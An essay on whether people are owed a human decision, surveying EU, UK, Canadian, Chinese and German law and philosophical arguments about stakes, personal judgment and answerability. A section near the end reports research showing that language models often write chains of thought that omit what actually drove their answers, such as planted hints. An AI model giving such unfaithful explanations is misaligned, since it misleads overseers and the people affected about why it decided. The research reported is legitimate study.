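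Departments can also reduce a system's score by 15% by taking enough precautions, such as consulting experts and checking data quality. A system that scores 58% can then drop to Level II and no longer need a human. This makes sense if the human is there to catch errors, because precautions also reduce errors, but much less sense if the person affected is owed a human decision for its own sake, because the precautions don't make the outcome matter any less to that person.

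The EU's AI Act uses a list, Annex III, rather than a score. The list covers uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. These uses include admitting students, filtering job applications, ending employment and helping judges apply the law to the facts. Four of the five test decisions are at least partly on the list. The Act exempts systems built exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

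A system's place on the list does not entitle anyone to a human decision. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing them must also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when there is reason to doubt it. A recruiter could do all of this without opening any applications. The closest the Act comes to a right to a human decision is a statement in its preamble that final decision-making in courts must remain human.

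China's law gives individuals more control, at least on paper. When an automated decision has a major influence on someone's interests, they may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Unlike the GDPR, the provision has no contract exception. It also has no rule about what follows a refusal, so it is unclear whether a lender must then have a human decide or may turn the customer away.

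Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, gives a person a narrower right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". When negotiators agreed on this wording, considering someone's views more or less implied a human reader. An employer might now say that a language model had considered an applicant's letter. The treaty does at least cover security services in principle, though states may make exceptions for them. States have been slow to ratify it.

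The US Blueprint came from the White House science office in October 2022 and never had legal force. It said people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favor of a human "where appropriate", which barely defines which decisions are covered. It was more specific about criminal justice, employment, education and health, where it called for human consideration before any adverse or high-risk decision.

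Part of the Blueprint's principle became binding on federal agencies in March 2024, when the White House budget office told them to offer human review, and opt-outs where practicable, when AI affected people's rights. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced these instructions with new ones that kept human oversight and a way to appeal for "high-impact" uses but dropped the general requirement to offer an opt-out.

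### How Britain and the EU are loosening their rules

Britain has made a similar change. Under the old rule, described in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), an organization could make a significant, solely automated decision only within limited exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in the UK, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Organizations may now generally make these decisions if they tell the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

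British law still covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, which are much the same decisions as before, but it gives people less protection in each. A British employer may let a program reject the applicant with 59 points, and she must then ask if she wants a human to review the decision.

The European Commission proposed changes of its own in November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus package. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes two proposals, one on data and one on AI. The data proposal replaced the right in Article 22 "not to be subject" to machine decisions with a rule allowing organizations to make them only where one of the exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

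The two versions logically allow the same decisions, since "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" are equivalent. The objection still has some merit, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. But the proposed change to the contract exception matters more. It would let an organization rely on the exception even if a human could make the decision. The employer with 2,000 applications would no longer have to argue that reading them was impractical.

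Member states at first resisted the change to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early compromise draft had removed it. Part of the change returned in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft that appears to restore the language of a right while keeping the looser contract exception. Its preamble adds that an organization with several equally effective automated options should choose the less intrusive one. Those options do not include having a person decide.

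None of this is law yet, so Article 22 remains unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on a position on the data package. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament also has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. On November 19 the French human rights league LDH published *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition's appeal to legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification.

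The AI proposal moved faster and became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July. The regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including the duty of human oversight, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. A hiring program already on the market by the new date can stay exempt until its design changes significantly, so an employer could keep using one well into the 2030s without the oversight duty applying.

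### What the lists share

Decisions about jobs, education, credit, public benefits and criminal justice recur in these texts, whether legislators listed them or regulators did so to explain a vague phrase. This is some evidence that people in very different countries see something in common among these decisions, but it doesn't show what, because a legislator concerned about harm, the judgment passed on a person or the employer's power would have written roughly the same list.

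Some of the lists' entries and gaps also have reasons unrelated to any theory of the right. Annex III includes safety systems for water supplies because a failure could be dangerous, not because households are owed a human decision about their water pressure. The lists omit decisions to kill because these laws don't cover defense.

The closest thing the AI Act has to a principle is risk, and the Commission can remove a use from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, once it no longer poses a significant risk. If hiring programs became accurate and fair enough to be removed, applicants could not determine from the list whether they were still owed a human decision.

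Some legislators have used a different kind of test. German administrative law rules out fully automated decisions where the official has discretion, and France's 1978 test was whether the decision assessed someone's behavior. Such tests give at least some answer for a landlord's program that chooses tenants. With a bare list, one can only ask whether choosing a tenant is more like granting a loan or setting the water pressure, and the answer depends on which similarities count.

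## Two tests of scope: high stakes and judging a person

Most of these laws come close to the simple principle that a human should decide whenever a lot is at stake for the person concerned. The principle fits both prison sentences and red lights. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka defends a right of roughly this kind. She argues that people deserve a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, even if an AI system would consistently reach the same conclusions as human experts.

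### What makes the stakes high

How much is at stake depends on severity, reversibility and alternatives, which do not always go together. Severity is how much better or worse off the person could end up. A decision is reversible if someone can later undo it or make up for it. Alternatives are other ways of getting the same thing, such as applying to a second bank after the first has refused a loan. A prison sentence is extreme in all three respects, since it can take years that nobody can give back, and the prisoner cannot choose another court.

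Other decisions are harder to rank. A week spent in a cell by mistake is short, but nobody can give it back. Losing a job may harm a person far more overall, but a new job can make up for most of the loss. A mortgage refusal matters little if the next bank approves the loan, but a great deal if every bank in the country buys its scores from the same agency. Anyone who wants humans to make the high-stakes decisions has to say how a short, permanent loss compares with a long, repairable one.

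The stakes also vary with the person. A €200 fine is an annoyance to a surgeon but may be a month's food to someone on benefits. If the right depended on the actual effect, someone would have to check each person's finances to find out whether a human had to decide the case. If a program did the checking, a machine would decide who got a human decision. Legislators avoid this problem by classifying whole types of decision, as Canada does with its questionnaire. But a fine then counts as minor even when it ruins the person who has to pay it.

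### The defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of a patient at risk of cardiac arrest and continuously measures the heartbeat. If the heart falls into a chaotic rhythm and stops pumping blood, the patient loses consciousness within seconds and will usually die within minutes. The device detects the rhythm by its speed and pattern, charges itself and delivers a shock without anyone weighing the patient's case. It can also give a painful shock for a harmless rhythm or fail to respond to a deadly one.

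Few decisions have higher stakes, but hardly any patient would want the device to wait for a cardiologist's approval. So high stakes alone cannot give people a claim to a human decision.

Some of the defibrillators on the walls of stations and gyms are fully automatic. They analyze the heartbeat of a person who has collapsed and give the shock without anyone pressing a button. Few people think this wrongs the person, who has not been examined by a doctor or agreed to anything. A defender of the stakes test might reply that a human did decide in the case of the implant, because a cardiologist chose the settings and the patient agreed to it, but that reply does not cover these automatic defibrillators.

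No human could act fast enough to replace the device, but that does not explain why nobody wants a human to decide. Suppose a cardiologist in a control room could watch every patient's heartbeat and press the button just as quickly, but made slightly more mistakes than the device. Most patients would presumably keep the device.

A better explanation comes from comparing the defibrillator's shock with one of Susienka's own examples, the refusal to pay for a life-saving treatment. The patient's life is at stake in both, yet someone who is content with a defibrillator may be outraged if an insurer's program turns down her treatment. The insurer has weighed her claim against its costs and concluded that she does not qualify, whereas delivering a shock involves no weighing of anyone else's interests and no conclusion about what she should get. If that explains the different reactions, they depend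 on the kind of decision and not on how much is at stake.

Susienka may be able to accept this, because she does not rely on stakes alone. She is mainly concerned with people who already have duties to the person affected, as judges have to defendants and doctors to patients.

The stakes test can also mislead when a decision affects many people slightly. A city's traffic computer might shorten crossing times by three seconds at a thousand junctions. Over a year that could kill several elderly pedestrians, so the setting arguably matters more than most prison sentences. Still, nobody demands a human decision at every crossing. A defender of the test can answer that the added risk to each pedestrian is tiny, and that the stakes should be measured by the effect on the person the decision is about. That answer is fair, but it adds a requirement that the decision be about a particular person.

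### Where a threshold could lie

High stakes might still be necessary for the right, even if they are not sufficient. Requiring them would keep the right from covering decisions about parking permits and flower shows.

Canada sets its threshold at a score of 50%. Officials can apply this easily, but they would struggle to defend it over 45% or 55%. That is not a serious objection by itself, because any voting age is slightly arbitrary too. But a voting age of 18 approximates the maturity to vote, and it is less clear what a score of 50% approximates. A threshold meant to catch errors should rise as machines improve. If the threshold is based on respect for the person, someone needs to explain why respect requires a human for a loss of €10,000 but not for a loss of €1,000.

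Susienka suggests basing the threshold on the kind of interest at stake. She thinks the decisions that need protection are probably those about our liberty, health and relationships, and she would leave the exact boundary to public debate. This threshold is easier to justify than a numerical one, because people can give reasons why liberty matters in a way that money does not. But it has two awkward results. The right would cover the defibrillator, because its decisions concern health. It would not cover jobs and university places as her list stands, so anyone who wants to include hiring would have to show that work belongs with liberty and health.

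Some governments instead let the outcome determine whether a person decides. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes how Norway's immigration directorate automates decisions on family residence and citizenship applications only when the answer is yes. A caseworker assesses all the others. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorization for visitors who do not need a visa, the system likewise approves applicants automatically if its checks find nothing against them, and officials handle the rest.

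The size of the stakes cannot explain this arrangement, because the same amount is at stake whether an application is approved or refused. A more likely explanation is that only applicants the state refuses will have a complaint. The arrangement makes sense for visas and citizenship, but it does not transfer easily to jobs or university places, where accepting one applicant often means rejecting another.

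### From a traffic light to a driver's record

The test of personal judgment starts from another feature of a prison sentence, which is that a court passes it on one particular person. A decision is a personal judgment if it assesses someone's conduct, character, merit or prospects rather than applying a fixed rule to everyone. An ordinary traffic light only applies a fixed rule, but changing it one step at a time helps show where assessment begins.

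The signals of a traffic light that changes every 60 seconds are official decisions, at least in Germany. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany*, a chapter on automation in German public administration, that lawyers there class them as general orders, which are official acts addressed to everyone in a certain situation. A driver has to obey a red light, but it is not a judgment about that driver.

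If the light uses road sensors to give the busier street a longer green, the outcome depends partly on what drivers do. One car's arrival may trigger the change, but any other car would have had the same effect, so the light still doesn't assess anyone. Algorithms already adjust speed limits on German motorways to the traffic in real time, and lawyers can class these limits as general orders too.

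Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* notes that speed cameras have automatically issued citations for years, identifying the car's owner by the license plate. But the owner may have lent the car to a friend or been taking a bleeding child to the hospital. Even enforcing the speed limit itself takes some judgment. Robohub describes an experiment in which Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement and found that the task took more thought than expected. A programmer has to decide, for instance, whether someone who drifts above the limit five times in ten minutes has committed one offense or five.

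Finally, the traffic light could use the police database to give priority to drivers with clean records. A woman with two old speeding convictions would then wait 40 seconds longer than a driver with a clean record would in her place.

When the only question is how much traffic there is, a driver has nothing to dispute. But the camera's citation rests on a claim about what one person did, and that person can say it is false. The citation still involves little judgment of the person, because the camera only compares two numbers and the fine is the same for everybody. The light with access to records involves more, since it treats some people as better drivers than others and rewards them for it.

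Less is at stake at the light, where a driver loses 40 seconds, than at the camera, where a driver is fined. Many people would still object more to the light, which is some evidence that being judged personally matters separately from the stakes. It is weaker evidence for a right to a human decision, because people would probably object just as much if a police officer stood at the junction, looked up each driver's record and waved through those with good ones. They may dislike the ranking itself, whether a person or a machine does it.

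*Artificially Intelligent Law* (Solum, 2019) imagines a traffic authority that combines most of these functions. In a future Shanghai, human officials cannot keep traffic moving at an intersection of ten major roads, three highways, six light rail lines and 23 walkways, so the city puts an AI system in charge. The system writes the traffic code, rearranges the lanes and tries out random changes to see which ones help. It fines drivers ¥2,000 for running a still stop sign and ¥5,000 for running a flashing one, and it revises the penalties as it learns how drivers respond. It also imposes jail terms for serious violations. Within two years the traffic flows smoothly.

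Lawrence Solum, a legal theorist, chose traffic because he expected an automated authority to cause little controversy there. He then asked readers to imagine similar systems for climate policy, prisons and terrorism, where the stakes are higher and the rules raise moral and political questions. But even his traffic authority makes some decisions that are hard to leave to a machine. It can move a lane without assessing anyone, while jailing a driver requires it to judge that driver's conduct, and jail is just as serious when the offense concerns traffic. The right to a human decision therefore has to apply to particular decisions within a subject such as traffic, rather than to the subject as a whole.

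The authority also sets each fine by modeling its effect on drivers in general. Someone who runs a flashing sign pays ¥5,000 because that amount deters others, and it may have little to do with how badly this driver behaved. A human legislature can set fines for the same reason, so this objection too is to the policy rather than the machine.

### Germany's rule on discretion

Some lawyers would draw the line more narrowly, at decisions that involve discretion, where the rules let the decision-maker choose between outcomes. The best-known example is section 35a, which was added to Germany's Administrative Procedure Act in 2017. The section, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

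An official has discretion if the facts are clear and the law still leaves a choice, such as whether to order the owner of an illegally built shed to pull it down. A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether someone meets a vague legal standard, such as fitness for the civil service, and courts review the official's assessment only to a limited extent. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found only a few practical examples of fully automated decisions under the section, such as vehicle registrations and notices demanding the broadcasting fee. The rule on broadcasting fee notices, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, also requires that there be no room for choice.

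The discretion test has clear advantages. It explains why a judge who can choose from a range of sentences differs from a speed camera that issues a fixed fine, and a lawyer can usually apply it by reading the statute. It also gives a sensible result for fixed benefits, because if the law entitles an applicant to exactly €312 a month, an official has no judgment to add and might make a mistake.

The discretion test gives strange results elsewhere, however. German law punishes murder with life imprisonment, and the judge normally has no choice of sentence. Section 35a does not apply to criminal courts, but if the test did, a program could pass the heaviest sentence in German law, provided that humans had reached the verdict. Yet a human would have to decide on a parking fine if wardens were allowed to give a warning instead. Legislators could also remove the right by making a penalty mandatory,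 and the convicted person would then lose both the chance of leniency and a human decision on the sentence.

The test also misses some decisions that take judgment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of the legal phrase "prevailing public interest". An official who applies it has no discretion in the strict sense, since courts can fully review the result, but deciding which interest prevails is not a calculation. Some scholars would read section 35a as ruling out automation in such cases too, though its legislative history does not support this reading.

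Commentators think the section was meant to confine automation to cases that computers could handle easily and courts could review in full. If so, the German rule reflects what computers could do in 2017 more than any view about what people are owed. The parallel rules for taxes and social benefits, however, allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, so authorities can automate more as technology improves.

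Some newer laws and proposals have moved away from the discretion test. Bavaria's 2022 digital act leaves out the ban on automating discretion. Instead, it requires regular checks of the algorithms, and authorities must offer people advice and hearings that are not digital. The Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a draft law, similarly argue that discretion does not in itself rule out full automation, because an authority can decide in advance how it will use its discretion and program that policy. In exchange, people could object to automation at the start of the procedure or have a human redo the decision afterward. Germany's federal government also plans a legal basis for fully automated acts, according to the industry association Bitkom.

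The Austrian idea works well for ordinary cases. An authority that waives late fees for anyone in the hospital can write that rule into a program. But legislators often grant discretion because they cannot foresee every case, and an official who has settled everything in advance cannot respond to an unforeseen one. Philosophers since Aristotle have called this response *equity*, which means departing from a general rule when applying it would be unfair in a particular case. Solum accepts that a system of fixed rules may be too rigid for equity, but he doubts that this objection applies to systems that learn. He adds that human regulators may not be very good at equity either.

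German law has a partial remedy. Since 2017, an authority that uses automatic systems has had to consider any significant facts that a person reports and the system would miss. Taxpayers can ask for an official to look at their case by filling in a special section of the tax return. This brings in a human when the case is unusual, whether or not the stakes are high or the official has discretion. However, it relies on people knowing that their case is unusual.

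### Treating people as individuals

The test of personal judgment often rests on an argument that the state should treat people as individuals. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), reconstructs this argument before rejecting it. According to the argument, the state should act against a person only on the basis of that person's own behavior or merits, and a scoring program fails to treat people as individuals because it classifies them by traits they share with a larger group. Susienka makes the same point in the first person, writing "I deserve a judgment about my case", and objects to the prospect of being judged by her zip code and her parents' actions.

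Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, traces the argument partly to Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea of dignity in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the state shoot down hijacked planes. The court thought the law treated the people on board as objects. But humans would have given the order to shoot, so a decision can treat people as objects even when a human makes it.

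Huq's main objection is that good human judgment also rests on generalizations. A judge may release a defendant before trial because he has a job and a family. That makes sense only if the judge believes that people with jobs and families usually return for trial. Programs can use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which is sometimes more than a busy judge has read. Huq adds that uniform rules can be fair because they ignore individual differences, as when a general draft makes everyone share the burden of defending a country.

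This defeats the claim that only machines generalize. Huq then considers a narrower version, in which the human has evidence about the individual and the machine has only statistics. Even then, he sees no obvious objection to using statistics for predictions. Governments require seat belts and vaccinations because of data about whole populations, and he asks why decisions about bail and parole should be different. But everybody has to wear a seat belt, whereas a judge who refuses bail puts a heavy burden on one person because of what similar people have done.

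Huq finds the argument stronger when the decision assigns blame for something in the past. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen was not blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Her belief depends on the screen's actual color, while the owner would have believed the same thing whatever color it was.

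Blaming people on the basis of statistics has the same defect as the owner's guess. If the police fined everyone who drove a model of car whose drivers usually speed, careful drivers would pay as much as reckless ones, and neither would have a reason to obey the speed limit. Huq concludes that such evidence weakens deterrence, but he doubts that this gives the driver a complaint, because deterrence is the state's interest and not the driver's. He seems to overlook the driver's own interest in being able to avoid punishment by obeying the law.

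Even so, the argument supports a right to be judged on evidence specific to the person, not a right to a human decision. A speed camera, which measures how fast a particular car was going, comes closer to treating the driver as an individual than a police officer who stops a young man in a sports car on a hunch. The officer is relying on a generalization about young men in sports cars.

### Sixty out of a hundred

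The difficulty with predictions is clearer with numbers. Suppose a program gives 100 people a high risk score, and 60 of them go on to commit another crime. A court then has to decide about Daniel, who has that score.

The court can say from the figures that 60% of people with Daniel's score reoffend. If it knows nothing else about him, it can also reasonably put his chance of reoffending at 60%, much as an insurer would. Susienka goes too far when she writes that probability tells us nothing about any individual case, because a patient who learns that an operation kills 60% of people in her condition has learned something important. But the court cannot say that Daniel will reoffend, still less that he deserves to be treated as if he already had. If it detains all 100 people with his score, it detains 40 who would have committed no crime. It will never find out which 40, because people in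 detention have little opportunity to prove the prediction wrong.

The 60% figure depends on which group Daniel is counted in, so it is not a fact about him in the way that his height is. Suppose 25 of the 100 people have steady jobs, and only five of those 25 reoffend. The other 75 include the remaining 55 reoffenders, a rate of about 73%. If Daniel has a steady job, his figure falls from 60% to 20%, although he has not changed. Both figures are correct for groups he belongs to. Adding his age, family and record would keep changing the figure, until the group contained only Daniel and there was no one else to calculate a rate from.

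A human judge who interviewed Daniel would also be judging him as a member of a group. She might notice the job that the program had missed, which would help him, but she would be moving him from one group to another, as a better program could have done. If treating Daniel as an individual means using the relevant facts about him and letting him add to them, then machines can do it in principle, and humans often fail to.

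Some people mean more than this by "treating someone as an individual." The judge could ask Daniel what he intends to do and treat his answer as a commitment, not only as evidence. Whether he reoffends is partly up to him, and a person who is told that people like him usually fail may feel that nobody has addressed him. This is the best reason to think that personal judgments call for a human. But it concerns how the judge relates to Daniel and does not depend on whether she generalizes about him.

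### Combining the tests

The stakes test and the personal judgment test each cover too much when used alone. The stakes test would cover a defibrillator that automatically determines whether to shock a patient. The personal judgment test would cover a language app that marks a pupil's pronunciation as poor, though this hardly wrongs her. Requiring a decision to meet both tests excludes these cases.

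| | Assesses a person's conduct, character, merit or prospects | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | Prison sentence | Defibrillator, draft lottery, landmine |
| **Low stakes** | Language app, light that ranks drivers | Ordinary traffic light |

The combined test works well for the draft lottery. In 1969 the United States decided the order in which it would draft young men, many of them for Vietnam, by drawing birth dates from a glass jar. A man's life could depend on the result, but drawing dates involved no judgment of him, and a computer could have done it just as well. When a man claimed that his conscience forbade him to fight, a local board of people considered whether he was sincere. This is roughly the division the combined test recommends, with humans making the high-stakes judgments about a person and the rest left to chance or machines.

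The combined test fails on landmines. A mine blows up whoever steps on it without assessing them, so the test leaves it out. Yet many people who want humans to decide about killing would say that a device that kills soldiers and children alike is worse than one designed to tell them apart. Either the right covers some decisions that involve no judgment about a person, or the objection to landmines doesn't rest on this right. A defender of the test could say that killing someone always requires a judgment about that person, and that the mine is wrong because it omits one. That is plausible, but it changes the test. The right would then also cover decisions that ought to involve such a judgment but don't, and someone would have to explain which decisions those are.

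The combined test is also uncertain for hiring, firing and university admission. These decisions all involve personal judgment, but the stakes depend on how many other employers or universities there are. One could require less to be at stake when the judgment is very personal. This would suit the case of a teacher whose dismissal rests on a judgment of her character, but nobody has proposed how much the requirement should fall as judgments become more personal.

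A deeper problem is that neither test refers to anything a human can do that a machine cannot. In the 1960s, a hospital committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would receive dialysis, which was then scarce, and considered factors such as their income and whether they went to church. The stakes were high and the committee was judging people, so its decisions met both tests. Many people were appalled, and some would have preferred a lottery. If the patients had a right to a human decision, the committee satisfied it, so defenders of the right have to explain what a human decision should have offered them besides a human decision-maker.

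## Answerability, respect and judgment by an equal

The Seattle patients could reasonably have wanted the committee to explain its choices to them and listen to their replies. Plato thought this mattered in ordinary medicine too. His *Laws* describes two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor, who mostly treats slaves, hurries between patients and prescribes what trial and error has taught him, without giving an explanation or listening to one. The free doctor asks how the illness began, learns from the patient and teaches the patient in return, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

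Tasioulas opens his chapter on AI and the rule of law with this passage and likens the slave doctor's training to that of a machine learning system. Plato's free doctor is also the better healer, so his results alone are a reason to choose him. But if both doctors prescribed the same medicine and both patients recovered, the free doctor's patient would arguably still have received something more, because she understood the treatment and took part in her own cure. Tasioulas looks for the same kind of value in the work of appeal judges, who decide what the law requires on a given set of facts.

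### Reasons that produce a decision

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule of law is valuable mainly because it respects people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them.
2. Courts fully respect this ability only if the legal reasons they give actually produced the decision, and if somebody has committed to the decision and can answer for it.
3. Machines cannot commit to a decision, and the reasons they give may not have produced it.
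4. A machine's decision therefore lacks something valuable, even when it is legally correct.

States announce laws in advance so that people can take them into account when deciding what to do. This is pointless if courts decide cases on some other basis, so court decisions have to match the law. The dispute is about what matching involves. A judge who settled every case by tossing a coin might, with luck, give the right verdicts for a week. Her verdicts would conform to the law, but she would not be following it. Tasioulas thinks people need assurance that a court decided as it did *because* of the law.

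An AI system can fail to give that assurance in four ways. It may offer no explanation, because the company keeps the system's workings secret or even the developers don't understand them. The explanation may be too technical for most people to follow. It may be clear but fail to justify the decision. Or the system may produce a real justification that had no influence on the decision.

Tasioulas illustrates the problem of a clear but useless explanation with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by checking for snow. He also cites Lex Machina, which apparently predicts the outcomes of US patent cases better than patent lawyers, using facts such as the judge's name and the law firms involved. If a court let such a system decide cases, it could truthfully tell an inventor that she lost partly because of the firm she hired. That would explain the result without giving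 a reason why she ought to have lost.

Suppose the court adds a second program that writes a learned opinion on patent law to support each verdict. The opinion may be sound, but Tasioulas calls such a justification "fool's gold" because it did not cause the decision it accompanies. The inventor has a practical reason to agree with him. Even if she showed that the opinion misread the statute, the first program would produce the same verdict, because it never used the statute.

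### Volokh's contest between judges and programs

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that only the results matter. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts assesses the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. If the panel finds the program's opinions at least as persuasive as the average judge's, Volokh would in principle let the program decide real cases, provided its makers could protect it from hackers.

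Volokh imagines two programs that might compete to persuade a panel. Judge Hal contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them by comparing each with the binding precedents. If Robby's opinions persuaded the panel more often, Volokh would choose Robby, although Hal comes closer to following rules. He values a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility only because they tend to produce fair and sound results. He also says he has carefully avoided asking an AI judge to explain *why* it reached its decision, and requires only that it offer reasons that support the decision.

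Volokh's best argument for this is that human judges are no different. People often don't know why they believed one witness and not another. They have a reaction, produced by the neural networks in their own brains, and then look for an explanation that will persuade others. He cites evidence that judges' feelings about the people in front of them often affect their decisions in ways the law does not allow.

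Tasioulas accepts that real judges may fall short of the ideal. He replies that it is at least possible for a human court to decide for the reasons it gives, so people can hope for this from a human court but not from a machine. That is little comfort to someone whose judge has rationalized a prejudice. The argument also assumes that machines can never decide for the reasons they give, and researchers have begun to test that assumption.

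### Whether language models mean what they write

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One way to test this is to plant a hint, such as telling the model that the answer to a trigonometry problem is 4. If the model answers 4 but gives a different answer without the hint, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it.

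*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that models usually gave the suggested answer and wrote a justification for it, but seldom mentioned the hint's influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have found similar problems without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which a model might answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. It also describes chains of thought that state nothing false but leave out important parts of the decision. A court opinion with such omissions would be hard to challenge, because the losing side would not know what to dispute.

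*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared a model's reasoning when it gave opposite answers to the same question. Pieces of reasoning that led to opposite answers were 96% as similar as pieces that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model tested whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. The legal equivalent would be two nearly identical opinions, one ending in a conviction and the other in an acquittal.

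Researchers can also alter the reasoning directly. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the text, the text probably had little effect on it. By this kind of test, the written reasoning sometimes does affect the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links its influence to task difficulty, and notes that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, though "far from perfect". *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) likewise reports that the reasoning matters more when a problem demands more computation. A model might therefore have to rely on its written steps to decide an intricate tax dispute, but not to form a quick impression of whether a job applicant seems suitable.

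These mixed results count against the strongest claims on both sides. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI systems by their nature cannot base decisions on the kind of reasons a valid judgment needs, because their output comes from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This claim is probably too sweeping if the steps a system writes out can sometimes determine its answer.

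The results are also a problem for Volokh. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* points out that training rewards models for reasons that satisfy human evaluators. A panel of experts would check for much the same quality, so a persuasive opinion is weak evidence that its reasons produced the verdict. Volokh could answer that he never claimed they did, but whether they did still matters for the quality of the verdicts, because the panel can read only a sample of opinions. If the reasons in them did not produce the verdicts, the sample reveals little about what the program will do in an unusual case. The wolf detector would have looked reliable until someone showed it a photo of a husky in the snow. Volokh himself warns that an AI judge might rely on irrelevant words in the lawyers' briefs, and that lawyers could learn to exploit this.

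Engineers may be able to fix unfaithful reasoning, and some programs never had it. A rule-based program that awards 20 points for a relevant degree does decide by the rules it reports. If the right to a human decision rested only on machines' failure to explain their decisions faithfully, it would not apply to such a program, and it might lapse altogether as language models improved.

### Standing behind a verdict

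Tasioulas accepts that an older, rule-based program might properly explain its decisions, but he thinks it still would not be answerable for them. A human judge commits to the law as a source of reasons for herself and for the people in court, to making her decisions match it, and to the particular verdict as the one it requires. She could have refused any of these commitments, so she is answerable in his sense, meaning that she can take responsibility for the verdict and others can call on her to justify it. A program can apply a rule perfectly but cannot consider whether to commit to it.

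Tasioulas thinks answerability is valuable in itself, because a losing party can appreciate it while believing that the judge was completely wrong. People also want their day in court when they expect to lose. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that offenders she had worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even if the human might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas sees some wisdom in their preference. Their preference is weak evidence for his view, though, since an offender might prefer a human because a human is easier to persuade to be lenient.

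Defenders of AI judges reply that the people who designed and adopted the system remain answerable. Tasioulas answers with his distinction between responsibility for a system and responsibility for a decision in a particular case. A minister who introduced a sentencing program could explain to everyone affected by it why it makes fewer mistakes than judges do. But if a burglar asked why he got four years and not three, the minister could only read out what the program had written, whereas a judge would answer to him for the sentence.

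The distinction is sound, but people already tolerate some decisions for which nobody answers in this way. When a statute fixes the penalty for an offense, the judge can say that the law left her no choice, and the legislators who had a choice never considered this defendant. The judge still answers for finding that the statute applied to him. It may be enough, then, for a person to answer for part of a decision.

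*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) raises a different challenge. It describes an imagined country, founded in 2030, where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. People can also ask the model for an advisory opinion. If a shopkeeper could find out before signing a contract exactly how the court would treat it, she could plan by the law far better than she can now. Since Tasioulas values the rule of law mainly for respecting people's ability to act on reasons, he has to count this in the machine's favor. He can do so, because he claims only that answerability is one value to weigh against others, case by case. But then answerability gives him a good reason to have human judges without establishing a right to one.

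The argument fits imprisonment best, because a sentence applies public rules to what somebody did and the prisoner is there to ask for reasons. It does not cover the traffic light or the defibrillator, which involve no verdict about anyone. Killing in war fits less well because the dead cannot ask for a justification, although a commander can still answer to their families or to a court. The argument also covers parking fines, since a motorist may want somebody to answer for a €20 fine and the argument does not depend on the size of the penalty. To exclude parking fines, a defender has to add a stakes requirement or say that answerability matters too little in minor cases to justify a right.

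### Who bears the moral weight

Susienka builds the stakes into the argument from the start. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect.
2. When a decision goes to the core of someone's life, recognition respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot bear that weight.
4. Leaving such a decision to an AI system therefore denies the person respect, even if the decision is correct.

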